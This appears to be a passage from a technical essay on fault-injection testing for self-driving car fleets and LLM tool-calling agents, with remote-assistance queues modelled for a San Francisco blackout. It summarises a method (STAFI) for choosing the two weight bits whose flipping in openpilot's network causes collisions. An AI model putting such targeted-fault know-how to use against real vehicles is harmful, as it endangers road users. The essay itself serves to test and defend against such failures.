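The researchers combined 20 versions of the six hallucination types with five probabilities, from 1% to 50%. Hallucinations could be permanent or intermittent. For a permanent one, a single random draw at the start decided whether it lasted the whole run. For an intermittent one, there was a new draw at every cycle of the control program. They ran each of the 200 combinations about 50 times. After discarding invalid runs, they had 9,661 runs with the injection module on and 8,695 with it off.

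The table gives the odds of a collision (the probability of a collision divided by the probability of none) relative to runs with the module off.

| Hallucination | What the control software receives | Relative odds of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One real car is missing | 5.20 |
| Blind region | All cars in a sector 40° to 60° wide are missing | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Cars appear 5° to 25° to one side | 2.52 |
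| Phantom | A car that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Latency | Positions that are 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | All cars appear nearer or farther by the same proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Overall, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high with the module on. Only about one run in a hundred had a collision without it, so the increase is two or three extra collisions per hundred runs.

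The ranking depends heavily on this junction. An angular drift of 25° to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but no drift to the left had a significant effect, probably because the traffic came from the left. Tampering with the third car in the stream cut the odds to about a quarter of the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues say their figures apply only to the scenario they tested.

The reported average closest distance to another car also fell, from 8.62 to 7.02 metres, with the module on. The hallucinations cannot account for the whole drop. In the runs with permanent hallucinations, the average probability of injecting anything was 18.2%, so more than four fifths of those runs should have been free of hallucinations. Even if the distance had been zero in all the rest, the average for these runs would have fallen by only 1.57 metres, but it fell by 1.73. Switching the module on probably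 changed something else, such as the timing of the control program.

The collision figures are easier to believe. The odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline at probabilities of 1% and 5%, but were 8.5 times the baseline at 50%.

### Choosing the worst two bits

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied targeted fault injection to the weights of the neural network in openpilot, a driver-assistance program that requires human supervision. The tests ran in the CARLA driving simulator. There are more than 53 billion ways to flip two bits in openpilot's network.

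STAFI ranks the network's weights by their influence on the path it predicts for the car, and keeps the top 100. It then flips individual bits in those weights and selects the flips that push the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction, such as forwards or to the left. Finally, it injects the faults when they would be dangerous. For example, it triggers the acceleration fault when the car is closing on the vehicle ahead and is less than about 2.5 seconds behind it.

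In 400 simulated one-minute drives, flipping selected bits at dangerous moments led to forward collisions in 24.5% of drives and side collisions in 61%. Flipping the same bits at random times led to forward collisions in 21.5% and side collisions in 59%. Flipping random bits at dangerous moments caused no collisions, so nearly all of the effect came from the choice of bits.

Zhao and colleagues report that STAFI found 29.56 times as many hazards as the best competing method. They calculated this figure by adding the rates of two hazards, following too closely and leaving the lane, and dividing STAFI's total of 118.25% by the competing method's 4%. Hazards making up one of the competing method's four percentage points also occurred in drives without any fault.

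The experiment shows how much damage two flipped bits can do, but does not estimate how often this would happen. Cosmic rays flip bits at random, so they are unlikely to hit the worst ones out of billions, though an attacker might target them. Common error-correcting memory can repair only one flipped bit in a stored word but can detect two, which would give a well-designed system a chance to stop using the damaged network.

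### Faulty tools for software agents

A software agent depends on tools such as search engines, databases and file systems, much as a car depends on its sensors. Testers can place an injector between the agent and a tool to delay, withhold or change the tool's answers. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an injector that also acts on calls to the language model and on messages between agents.

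*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault injector for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The injector can garble characters, substitute wrong words, return the wrong type of data, report an error, delay a reply or withhold it. To decide how often to use each fault, the team classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source tool projects. Error messages made up 71% of the mix, and 91% of the faults were permanent.

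The experiment used 25 tasks, two open models of different sizes and three software frameworks for running agents. The agents attempted each task without an injector, with one that passed everything through unchanged, and with one that introduced faults. The pass-through runs showed that the injector itself had no significant effect. The same kind of check would have helped to explain the distances in the hallucination study.

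Over 1,350 runs, faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The model with 120 billion parameters did not keep a larger share of its score than the one with 20 billion. It also completed slightly fewer tasks under faults, 91.1% compared with 95.6%, though that difference could be due to chance.

Part of the drop came from the missing tools rather than from how the agents handled the failures. If a tool that supplies live data is permanently broken, even a perfect agent can only report the problem. Scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about games, but by only 19% on unit conversions, which a model can do without a tool. The scoring, done by another language model, had a related weakness. One agent scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task although it did its conversions from memory instead of using the tool being tested.

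*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injected a single fault into each task, which usually left the agent a way to recover. In 1,920 trials with six models, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases when the tool returned an explicit error, but only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool worked correctly. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

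Kraishan also measured whether the agent left its files, bookings and other data in the same state as in a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs by the same model matched only 63.3% of the time, which is the baseline. The match rate fell to 39.9% when a tool disappeared, but only to 60.4% after a wrong value. However, this measure misses some mistakes caused by wrong values, because an agent can repeat a wrong price to the user without changing any data.

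The models in both experiments are well behind the best available at the end of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The weakness for quiet errors also appears in *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), which tested five agents on 120 scenarios. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77, and most failures came from agents confidently using wrong tool outputs. To keep the comparison fair, AgentCheck records the tool outputs in a normal run and replays them in the faulty run until the agent's actions diverge.

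*SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool call may reveal the correct value before the agent acts, after it acts or not at all. An agent that gives a wrong final answer may therefore have ignored a visible contradiction or never had a chance to see one, and these are different defects.

### Limits of testing one system at a time

The choice of faults limits what any of these experiments can find. DriveFI's designers wrote its list of 41 fault types, so a problem missing from the list could not appear in the results. Drawing faults from real reports helps, but people seldom report a glitch that disappears before they can reproduce it. Iannillo and colleagues drew their faults this way, and only 9 of the 1,905 they injected were brief or intermittent. Combinations of faults are harder still to cover, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of faults.

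Simplified test conditions can also mislead. DriveFI's equations ignore skidding, and the hallucination study takes the positions of other cars from the simulator instead of from simulated cameras. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) reports tests of 72 distortions of camera and lidar data, first on recordings and then, where the hardware could keep up, in a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. Some distortions that barely changed the software's output on recordings led to lane departures or collisions when the car was driving itself. Others looked serious on recordings but had little visible effect on the road. The study did not compare road tests with a driving simulator, so it does not show how large a simulator's error would be.

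For fleets, the biggest limitation of these tests is how they define failure. A car standing at a dark traffic signal needs no distance to stop, so DriveFI's δ stays positive while it waits. By that measure, the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout would normally count as safe. In the hallucination study, a car that never finds a gap to cross ends its run without a collision, and Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies also count unsuccessful crossings. AVFI's share of trips completed on time would fall if a car were stranded, but it would not include the delay to an ambulance stuck behind that car.

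Testers could use the same methods to examine how a car depends on human help. They could delay the remote assistant's answer by 13 minutes, roughly the response time in the invented surge, and see whether the car blocks the lane or finds somewhere to park. But they would have to choose the length of the delay themselves, because in a test with one car and one assistant, no other cars would be waiting and the answer would otherwise arrive within seconds.

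## Simulating many failures at once

A fleet-level simulation calculates that delay instead of having testers choose it. It models the cars, their remote assistants and the surrounding streets together, so a car's wait depends on how many other cars are requesting help at the same time.

### The parts and how they connect

Six parts are enough for a first version.

| Part | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
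| Shared events | A list of causes, each with a place, start time and duration | Dark signals, closed roads, crowds, weak mobile coverage |
| Vehicles | Nearby signals and traffic, answers from assistants, battery charge | Movements, stops, requests for help |
| Road traffic | Positions of all vehicles, closed roads | Travel times, queues, blocked junctions |
| Communications | Requests and answers, coverage at each location | The same messages, on time, late or lost |
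| Assistance queue | Requests, staff on duty, time needed per request | Answers, jobs for roadside crews |
| Emergency services | Calls from the public, travel times, hotline response | Arrival times, hotline calls, cars that crews move themselves |

The parts affect each other in loops, several of which appeared in the San Francisco stoppages. Waiting cars slow traffic, which leads to more requests, flat batteries and late tow trucks. Calls to the hotline may also take staff away from the cars. When the mobile network loses an answer, the car repeats its request and takes up an assistant's time twice. A team that tested each part separately, with fixed inputs, would miss these effects.

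Smith says a car may reject everything its assistant suggests, so simulated cars need to be able to do the same. Emergency services also get busier during the same event. San Francisco's fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from the morning of the December 2025 blackout, compared with a daily average of 507, according to SFMTA. Stuck cars add to that work, because first responders often have to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system themselves, as *When Stopping Fails* (2026) notes.

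A default setting in traffic software can also hide the jams that a test is meant to detect. SUMO, a widely used open-source traffic simulator, removes any vehicle that has been stationary for 300 seconds. The rule stops a simulation from locking up for unrelated reasons, but it could clear traffic stuck behind a robotaxi. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) keeps the rule when comparing traffic signal controllers, and warns that it tends to favour those with the most removals, because each removal clears congestion that the controller caused.

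Researchers have built several of these parts, but apparently nobody has published a simulation of a robotaxi fleet in a power cut. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, combined a traffic simulation with a queue of remote supervisors. They modelled cars joining motorways at 1,097 merge points in California and found that remote supervision needed over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in every car. The traffic came from historical records, so the result describes ordinary demand. *Modeling Disruptions to Urban Metabolism using Interconnected Networks* (2026) simulates how the loss of electrical substations affects traffic on 4,799 road segments in a hypothetical city, but it leaves out local streets.

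*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) shows how much demand for remote help can rise when many vehicles need it at once. If every vehicle in the United States drove itself and needed five minutes of help once per 397 hours of driving, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support them all. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment. If they all called at once, clearing the calls would take about 40 minutes, even with all 19,072 operators on duty and otherwise free.

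### Switching off a hundred signals

The invented fleet of 800 cars and 35 assistants can illustrate what an experiment would measure. Suppose its city has 1,000 traffic signals and a moving car reaches one every minute. A power cut darkens 100 signals, scattered across the city, for three hours. A moving car then meets a dark signal every 10 minutes on average and requests confirmation at half of them, which adds one request every 20 minutes. Combined with its ordinary request every 30 minutes, the car sends a request every 12 minutes on average.

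The table shows this base case and five variations, each with one change, once the queue has stopped growing. A junction counts as blocked if at least two cars are waiting there for an answer. The ambulance crosses five of the dark junctions and loses two minutes at each blocked one. Recovery is the time from when power returns until no car has to wait for a free assistant.

| Case | Average response | Blocked junctions | Ambulance delay | Recovery |
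|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10.9 min | 66 | 6.6 min | 24 min |
| 1,000 cars | 16.6 min | 86 | 8.6 min | 60 min |
| 400 cars | 1.1 min | 2 | 0.2 min | Immediate |
| 70 assistants | 1.0 min | 5 | 0.5 min | Immediate |
| Requests at a quarter of dark signals | 5.7 min | 21 | 2.1 min | 14 min |
| One answer in five lost | 16.6 min | 77 | 7.7 min | 57 min |

These figures come from the queue formulas for a finite fleet, with the waiting cars spread at random over the dark junctions. They leave out the effect of congestion on requests, so a full simulation would probably give worse results.

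Adding 200 cars raises the average response time by about half but more than doubles the recovery time, because ordinary requests from a fleet of 1,000 leave the assistants very little spare capacity.

Doubling both the fleet and its assistants, from 400 cars with 35 assistants to 800 cars with 70, leaves the response time almost unchanged but raises the number of blocked junctions from two to five. The city still has the same number of junctions, so waiting cars are more likely to end up at the same one.

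A poor network has the same effect on the average response as 200 extra cars, but a much greater effect on the longest wait. If assistants take requests in order and the network loses nothing, every car waits about as long as the average. If a lost answer sends the car to the back of the queue, each attempt takes about 13 minutes. About one request in 125 fails three times in a row, and those cars wait at least 53 minutes. Letting a car keep its place would remove most of these long waits without extra staff. The 57-minute recovery time assumes the network is still poor when the power returns. Recovery would take 28 minutes if the network recovered at the same moment as the power.

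To find the fleet size at which the fallback stops working, the operator must first set a target, such as an average response time of no more than two minutes. It then repeats the experiment with increasingly large fleets, many times at each size because requests arrive at random, and notes the size at which runs begin to miss the target. In this example, the formula gives a limit of about 490 cars, which random variation would lower slightly.

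On a day without dark signals, the same 35 assistants could support about 1,120 cars within the two-minute limit. A company growing from 400 cars to 1,000 would pass the blackout limit long before its daily figures showed any strain. With 490 cars, its assistants would be busy less than half the time on an ordinary day.

Each run should also continue well after the power returns, to find the separate limit at which the fleet no longer recovers by itself.

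### How many stopped cars break up a city

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known simulation of many cars stopping at once. It examines what would happen to Manhattan's streets if an attacker disabled many connected cars simultaneously.

They began with a single three-lane road. Each simulated driver adjusted speed to the car ahead and changed lanes when that brought the surrounding traffic closer to its drivers' preferred speeds. After 100 seconds, the researchers froze a random selection of cars. Over the range of traffic they tried, the traffic behind the frozen cars stopped completely in about 85% of runs. In the other 15% it kept moving slowly, and almost no runs fell in between.

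The reason is geometric: a road closes only when stopped cars happen to line up across all its lanes. For a two-lane road of length L with n stopped cars in each lane, the probability of closure is

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)(2 − s/L)]^(n²)

where s is 14 metres, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. The exponent is n² because every stopped car in one lane can pair with every stopped car in the other. On a one-kilometre road, three stopped cars per lane give a 22% chance of closure and six give 64%. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2017), in *Collective behavior and emergent risks*, had already found the same pattern with two other models of driving, so it doesn't depend much on how the simulated drivers behave.

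The team calculated this probability for every street in Manhattan, closed streets at random with those probabilities, and checked which junctions were still connected. The network broke into separate pieces at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane. That is about 10% of the cars that would fit on the streets, or 30% of those present in moderate traffic. Access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply at the same point.

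With 2,500 stopped cars, over 95% of the street network remained open. Waymo had a third as many cars, 829, in the affected part of San Francisco during the blackout, and they did not all stop at once. By this measure the city's street network was far from breaking up, yet an ambulance still arrived 40 minutes late. Stopped cars can block much of a neighbourhood well before they break up the whole network. In one of the Manhattan runs, 2,500 stopped cars closed more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

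The Manhattan model also ignores junctions. The researchers justified this by estimating that cars stopping at random would block only about one junction in the whole borough. Robotaxis at dark signals stop at junctions rather than at random, because the rule that makes them wait applies there, and one car at a junction can obstruct two streets. Fewer of them would therefore break up the network. But the model's cars never move again once stopped, while over 96% of the long stops in San Francisco ended with the car driving on.

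The model is also static, so it does not show a jam spreading. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) used SUMO to block roads on a small grid of one-lane streets. Traffic backed up from the blockage to the next junction, cut off the roads that met there, and eventually filled the whole grid. Vivek then applied the resulting equations to Boston, where almost 80% of the fastest rush-hour routes pass through 5% of the junctions. Half the city filled with stationary traffic within two to four hours, depending on how many junctions were blocked at the start.

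The Boston estimate is probably too pessimistic. In the equations, every driver whose route is blocked joins the jam, but real drivers turn round or stay at home. Still, because many routes pass through the same junctions, testers should run the 100-signal experiment with the 100 busiest signals as well as with 100 random ones. An operator could also tell its cars to avoid waiting at the busiest junctions.

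Vivek and colleagues also found that if a city's connected cars were divided among 20 separate networks, hacking any one network would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up Manhattan's road network. A robotaxi company could apply the same principle to accidental faults by sending software updates to a small part of its fleet at a time.

### Choosing which faults to combine

Dark signals are one type of fault, and a real emergency involves several. With 50 types of fault, there are 1,225 possible pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four. At ten minutes per simulation, one computer would take nine days to simulate the pairs, four and a half months for the triples and over four years for the sets of four. These times assume one run per combination, with all the faults starting at the same time.

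Testers of ordinary software often cover all the small combinations of settings by including many of them in each test. For 50 settings that can each be on or off, nine well-chosen tests can cover all four on/off combinations of every pair. The method works poorly for faults, because eight of those nine tests would have about 30 faults active at once. The simulated city would stop working every time, and nobody could tell which pair was responsible. Testers therefore need a separate run for each pair of faults. This is feasible, but it misses any failure that requires three faults.

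Another approach starts from shared causes. The San Francisco blackout turned off traffic signals, cut power at Waymo's own facilities and increased the number of emergency calls. It also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios. A tester working up from pairs of faults would be unlikely to reach this combination of four, but could find it by asking what a power cut would affect. A list of perhaps 20 causes, such as an earthquake, a bad software update or a festival, gives a manageable set of tests. However, people have to think of the causes, and they can miss some. A list written before July 2026 might have included fireworks crowds but not flat batteries.

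Lineage-driven fault injection works backwards from a successful run. Alvaro helped develop the method for software that runs on many computers, and describes it with Tymon in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*. A tool records the run and traces everything that contributed to the good outcome. It then calculates which combinations of faults would have removed every route to that outcome, and injects one of them. If the outcome fails, the test has exposed a bug. If the system succeeds by a route missing from the tool's model, the tool adds that route and calculates again.

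For a robotaxi, the good outcome might be that the car clears a dark junction within five minutes. Suppose it can do so in three ways: by crossing on its own judgement, by getting an assistant's answer over either of two mobile networks, or by having a roadside crew move it. There are six relevant faults. The car may be unsure (U), the assistants may be overloaded (Q), either network may be down (N1, N2), the crew may be stuck in traffic (J), or no crew may be free (K). The outcome fails only if

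U and (Q or (N1 and N2)) and (J or K)

No pair of faults satisfies this condition, and only two of the 20 possible triples do: {U, Q, J} and {U, Q, K}. The only other minimal combinations have four faults: {U, N1, N2, J} and {U, N1, N2, K}. Four experiments, one for each combination, therefore cover every basic way for the outcome to fail.

The calculation treats each fault as present or absent, but an overloaded operations centre still answers, only too late. Alvaro and Tymon offer a partial solution. They note that a program waiting for a reply cannot distinguish a very late message from a lost one, and they suspect that injecting only delays between components would reveal most fault-handling bugs. The tool would still need a threshold for when a reply is too late, and only a model of the queue can show whether a particular event causes that much delay.

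The methods work best together because working backwards identifies the combinations of failures that matter, and the list of causes shows which of them could plausibly happen at once. A power cut can produce U, Q and J within an hour, so this combination deserves the most detailed simulation.

### Breaking cloud services on purpose

Companies also inject faults into their large internet services while customers are using them, a practice known as chaos engineering. Netflix pioneered it with tools such as Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers. LinkedIn, Microsoft and Uber later built their own versions. Newer tools can make individual requests fail, so engineers can limit an experiment to a small share of users.

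Netflix also put lineage-driven fault injection into regular use. The tool used the company's records of how its programs call each other to choose which failures to try, and a separate system injected them. According to Alvaro and Tymon, it found 11 critical bugs in applications that customers use. Alvaro is reporting on his own method, but the result comes from a large commercial service rather than a laboratory prototype.

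Before that, choosing the faults required rare expertise. A chaos engineer would interview several teams, build a mental picture of how their programs depended on each other, and look for weak points. Alvaro and Tymon argue that this approach cannot keep up with software that changes constantly. Robotaxi operators have a similar problem, because their cars, staffing and service areas change from month to month.

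Disaster exercises test staff as well as systems. Google has run a company-wide programme of them, called DiRT, since 2006, with scenarios such as an earthquake that cuts off its California headquarters. Such an exercise can show that the only person who knows a password is unreachable, which switching off servers would not reveal.

### What to try on a live fleet

Live experiments on a robotaxi fleet should be limited to faults that leave every car able to drive away, because a stranded car can block an ambulance, and ending the experiment would not undo the delay. Cloud experiments carry less risk because an engineer can usually end them within seconds, and the worst result for most customers is a film that stops playing.

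Several useful tests are still possible. An operator could close one of its assistance centres at a quiet hour and check that the others take over the work. It could ask off-duty assistants to log on without warning and time how long they take. It could order parked cars to leave a district and count how many do. City dispatchers could call the hotline at random times. The operator could also give its cars a new rule for blackouts and have them record what the rule would have made them do, without acting on it.

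Testers should use a closed track when they cut a moving car's connection or delay the answers it receives by several minutes, and simulation when the scenario involves a hundred traffic signals without power and a stranded ambulance.

Simulation is a poor guide to how people behave under pressure, so an operator also needs a staffed drill. The drill could replay recorded requests to real assistants at the rate of a surge while dispatchers call the hotline with invented emergencies. Keeping all 35 assistants at the invented centre busy for an hour would take about 2,100 requests. The organisers would measure how long each answer takes, how many answers are wrong and whether anyone notices that the requests have a common cause. The first two measurements can then replace guesses in the simulation. In the table above, every assistant takes one minute per request even after three hours of surge,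 which is probably optimistic.

San Francisco wants regulators to require tests that include tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario, and on-road exercises when a public agency requests them. SFMTA observes that companies have cooperated best with local agencies while their permits were pending, which suggests that voluntary drills would become rarer once a company had its permit. Smith notes that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended scenario planning and emergency plans for automated transport.

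### Whether a simulation only repeats its builders' assumptions

A sceptic could object that the builders of a simulation decide in advance what can go wrong in it. If they leave out batteries, no simulated car will run out of charge, and if they assume that assistants never tire, the queue will always clear on schedule. An operator could then present a reassuring result that the builders' assumptions guaranteed.

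Writing down the assumptions helps outsiders challenge them. MIT reports that researchers from several universities and Google DeepMind have proposed a structured way to document the data, modelling choices and constraints behind studies of autonomous fleets. A city could then test the same policy under different levels of demand before allowing a large deployment. But documentation only covers assumptions the builders know they have made.

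A stronger reply is that a team can check its simulation against real incidents. The San Francisco blackout provides several figures to compare, including the counts of crossings and long stops and the time when requests surged. The team could adjust its model until it reproduced some of these figures, then check whether it also predicted others, such as the number of cars that someone had to retrieve. The Wuhan outage would be a harder test for a model fitted only to dark signals, because nobody reported any disturbance outside the fleet.

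Robot operators already do something similar with smaller faults. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 30 fault incidents on 22 of the 96 robots in one fleet. Nineteen of the incidents began with a computing or network problem. The researchers replayed the recorded data to see how other designs would have performed. With this method, engineers don't need to invent faults, but 30 incidents are unlikely to include the worst that can happen.

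Even a model that reproduces an incident perfectly may wrongly predict how much a change would help. In the 100-signal experiment, the average response time is 10.9 minutes with 35 assistants and requests at half of the dark signals. It is also 10.9 minutes with 25 assistants and requests at about 14% of them. The two versions can't be told apart by response time alone, but ten extra assistants would cut it to about 5.8 minutes in the first and about 2 minutes in the second.

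A simulation whose absolute numbers are wrong can still compare designs reliably, but only if the same design performs best in every version of the model that fits the known facts. Here the better option depends on the number of assistants. With 35, halving the requests at dark signals works as well as hiring ten more people. With 25, it leaves the response time at about 7 minutes, and hiring is clearly better. More facts would leave fewer versions to check. For the San Francisco blackout, the most useful addition would be the number of assistants on duty that evening, which Waymo has not published.

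## Testing interpretation separately from detection

Delays in a simulated fleet don't show whether the cars misinterpreted the power cut or interpreted it correctly and followed a bad rule. To distinguish the two, testers have to record how each car interpreted the dark traffic signal and compare that with what actually happened in the simulation.

### What a correct interpretation includes

A car at a dark signal has to correctly judge the cause, extent, severity and urgency of the problem, and whether the response it is considering is feasible. The cause may be a failed power supply or a blown fuse, and the extent may be a district or a single junction. Severity is how much harm the problem can do, and urgency is how soon the harm will begin. Feasibility matters because requesting help is little use if 450 other cars are already waiting for it.

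This list adds the cause to Wanjari's definition of interpretation. Feasibility falls between interpretation and decision, but it belongs in a test of interpretation because the length of the queue is a fact that the car can get wrong before it chooses an action.

The probability that every stage goes right is a product:

P(correct outcome) = P(detect) × P(interpret | detect) × P(decide | interpret) × P(act | decide)

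Each factor after the first is the probability that one stage succeeds, given that all the earlier stages did. Suppose the four factors are 0.99, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.90, which gives a product of 0.593. Perfect detection would raise it only to 0.599, while improving interpretation from 0.70 to 0.80 would raise it to 0.677.

An end-to-end test measures only the product of the detection and interpretation rates. A car that detected 70% of dark signals and interpreted 99% of those correctly would score 0.693, the same as a car with the two rates reversed, but its engineers would need to work on the cameras. To measure interpretation alone, testers can write "signal dark" directly into the perception output, so any remaining error must arise after detection. If the car interprets 140 of 200 such cases correctly, the estimated interpretation rate is 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from about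 0.63 to 0.76.

The product leaves out good outcomes due to luck. A car that mistakes a district-wide power cut for a blown fuse may still stop, take its turn and cross safely. Such luck is common when little else is going wrong, so a fleet can misinterpret small outages for years without anyone noticing.

### The same view with two meanings

A paired test shows the car the same local evidence (camera images, map and nearby traffic) in two situations that call for different interpretations. The signal ahead is the only dark one in the city in the first version, and one of a hundred in the second.

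A system that sees only local evidence cannot score more than 50% on such pairs. Suppose it answers "isolated" with probability p. It must do so with the same p in both versions, because it receives the same input. It is right with probability p when the fault is isolated and 1 − p when it is not, so its average score is

(p + 1 − p) / 2 = 1/2

A system that sometimes gives no answer scores lower. Testers can be stricter and give credit only when both answers in a pair are right. Under that rule, a system that always gives the same answer to the same input scores zero.

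The pairs have to be balanced. If 990 of 1,000 test cases involve a single dark signal, as they might in a sample from ordinary driving, a system that always answers "isolated" scores 99%.

Testers can build pairs for each part of the definition.

| Part tested | What the car observes in both versions | One meaning | The other meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | No connection to the company | The car's own radio has failed | The company's servers have failed |
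| Extent | A dark signal | One signal is out | A hundred are out |
| Severity | Water across the lane | 5 centimetres deep | 50 centimetres deep |
| Urgency | The car is blocking a narrow street | Nobody needs the street | An ambulance is two minutes away |
| Feasibility | A dark signal and an unsent request | An assistant is free | 450 cars are waiting |

The car needs some other source to tell the two meanings apart, such as reports from other cars, a utility's outage map or a message from dispatchers. Without one, better reasoning cannot raise its score above half, so the engineers have to give it more information.

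Perfect pairs are rare on real streets. In a power cut, for example, the shop windows and street lamps are dark too, and the car may be able to see the next signal down the road. Testers can keep these clues to see how much a car can work out alone, or remove them to see how well it uses outside information.

A system could also pass by treating every message as an alarm. To catch this, testers need some pairs in which the outside information changes but the right answer stays the same, such as when the hundred dark signals are in another city. They should also include information that is late or wrong. Waymo now marks regions that have lost power, and a test could set the mark 20 minutes late, draw its boundary one street off, or leave it in place after the power returns. Waymo's filing describes the marking system but gives no test results for it.

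All these tests need a record of the car's interpretation, but some driving programs may have no variable for the extent of an outage. Testers then have to infer the car's interpretation from its behaviour. For example, they could offer the car a detour through a junction two streets away, which may be worth taking if only one signal is dark but is pointless if all the signals are.

### The failure-semantics proposal

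Wanjari uses the term "failure semantics" for what a detected condition means in context, and argues that engineers measure the wrong things. Diagnostic coverage, a standard safety figure, gives the probability that a system detects a fault, not that it responds sensibly. Average time between failures does not reflect when those failures happen. If two systems both fail once every 1,000 hours on average, but one fails at random moments and the other mostly at critical ones, the second is far more dangerous.

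Wanjari proposes "semantic contracts" between the parts of a system. Under such a contract, a car's perception software would report a dark signal along with its confidence, how many other cars report the same thing, and over what area. The component that chooses a response would check that the response can work, and might suspend the service once the queue of confirmation requests passed a threshold. Engineers would test this by injecting rare, serious faults and scoring how well the system interprets them as well as whether it detects them. Wanjari suggests that simulating a hundred simultaneous signal failures would have exposed the shortage of assistants before the San Francisco blackout.

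By the proposal's criteria, nearly every part of the interpretation during the blackout contained an error. In Wanjari's account, each car treated its own junction as isolated, rated a regional emergency as a moderate problem, and accepted a long wait for confirmation when it should have cleared the junction. Nothing checked whether the assistants could handle the load. The cars also pursued only their own caution, which impeded traffic and emergency crews.

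The account fits the known events but has little support. The paper reports no experiment, yet it describes the blackout as "empirical validation" of its ideas. Analysing an incident from outside, after the fact, can illustrate a theory but does little to test it. The paper also overstates two facts. It credits Waymo with "perfect detection accuracy", whereas Waymo says only that its cars recognised dark signals in "the vast majority of situations". It also describes every car as requesting confirmation, but by Waymo's account only some did.

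More fundamentally, Wanjari infers from the cars' behavior how they interpreted the outage. A car waiting at a dark signal looks the same whether it has misclassified the power cut as a blown fuse or has full information about the outage and a rule that still requires confirmation.

Philip Koopman's diagnosis points instead to a lack of capacity, and the surge in requests supports it. But Waymo's new alert for such surges supports Wanjari, because it suggests that no automated process had combined hundreds of requests into a single conclusion about the district.

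An experiment could separate the two diagnoses by varying information and staffing independently. Suppose that in the invented fleet of 800 cars in a city with 1,000 signals, a car with reliable information about the outage sends no confirmation requests. The queue formulas then give these average response times, including the minute an assistant takes to answer.

| Dark signals | Cars know the extent | 35 assistants | 70 assistants |
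|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 10.9 min | 1.0 min |
| 100 | Yes | 1.0 min | 1.0 min |
| 300 | No | 17.4 min | 6.0 min |
| 300 | Yes | 1.0 min | 1.0 min |

We cannot tell which diagnosis is better from an outage with 100 dark signals, because doubling the staff and providing information both remove the delay. If 300 signals are dark, providing information still removes the delay, but doubling the staff leaves a six-minute response time.

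These figures assume that cars stop requesting confirmation once they receive the extent of the outage, and an experiment on the real software would have to check this. Testers could give the cars the true extent without changing the staffing or the confirmation rule. If the delays disappeared, the missing interpretation would be enough to explain them. If the cars kept sending requests, the defect would be in the rule. In a jam after a fireworks show, information about its extent might not reduce the requests at all, and Koopman's diagnosis would then be more useful.

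### Faults that systems detected and mishandled

The best statistics on mishandled faults come from computing. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software explicitly signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. The same was true of only 25% of the other failures.

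The developers had anticipated the errors but written careless responses to them. In a quarter of the catastrophic cases, the program ignored the error or merely logged it. In 8%, it shut down the whole cluster of computers in response to a broad class of errors. One production cluster of 4,000 machines went down because a developer had left only a log message and a "TODO" note in place of a response. Running the error-handling code once in a test would have exposed the mistake in 23% of the catastrophic failures.

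In many of these cases, nobody had written an interpretation stage. One case, in the Hadoop file system, is a clear misinterpretation. Hadoop keeps several copies of each block of data on different machines. A computer with faulty memory read block after block, found that each seemed damaged, and reported every copy as corrupt. The coordinating server accepted the reports and marked the blocks as unrecoverable, so all users lost the data. When one reader reports every block as corrupt, the most likely explanation is a fault in the reader, but the server handled each report separately.

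Yuan and colleagues studied reported failures, so errors that the software handled well never entered the sample. The 92% therefore doesn't measure how often detected errors are mishandled, or how often mishandled errors cause disasters. Their most encouraging finding for testers is that 98% of the 198 failures could be reproduced on three machines or fewer. Testers can often reproduce a careless response to an error with three robotaxis, even though they can't reproduce a jam with so few.

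A fatal road accident shows the same gap between detection and interpretation. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds, its software repeatedly switched the classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each switch, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it kept predicting that the pedestrian was standing still or moving along the next lane.

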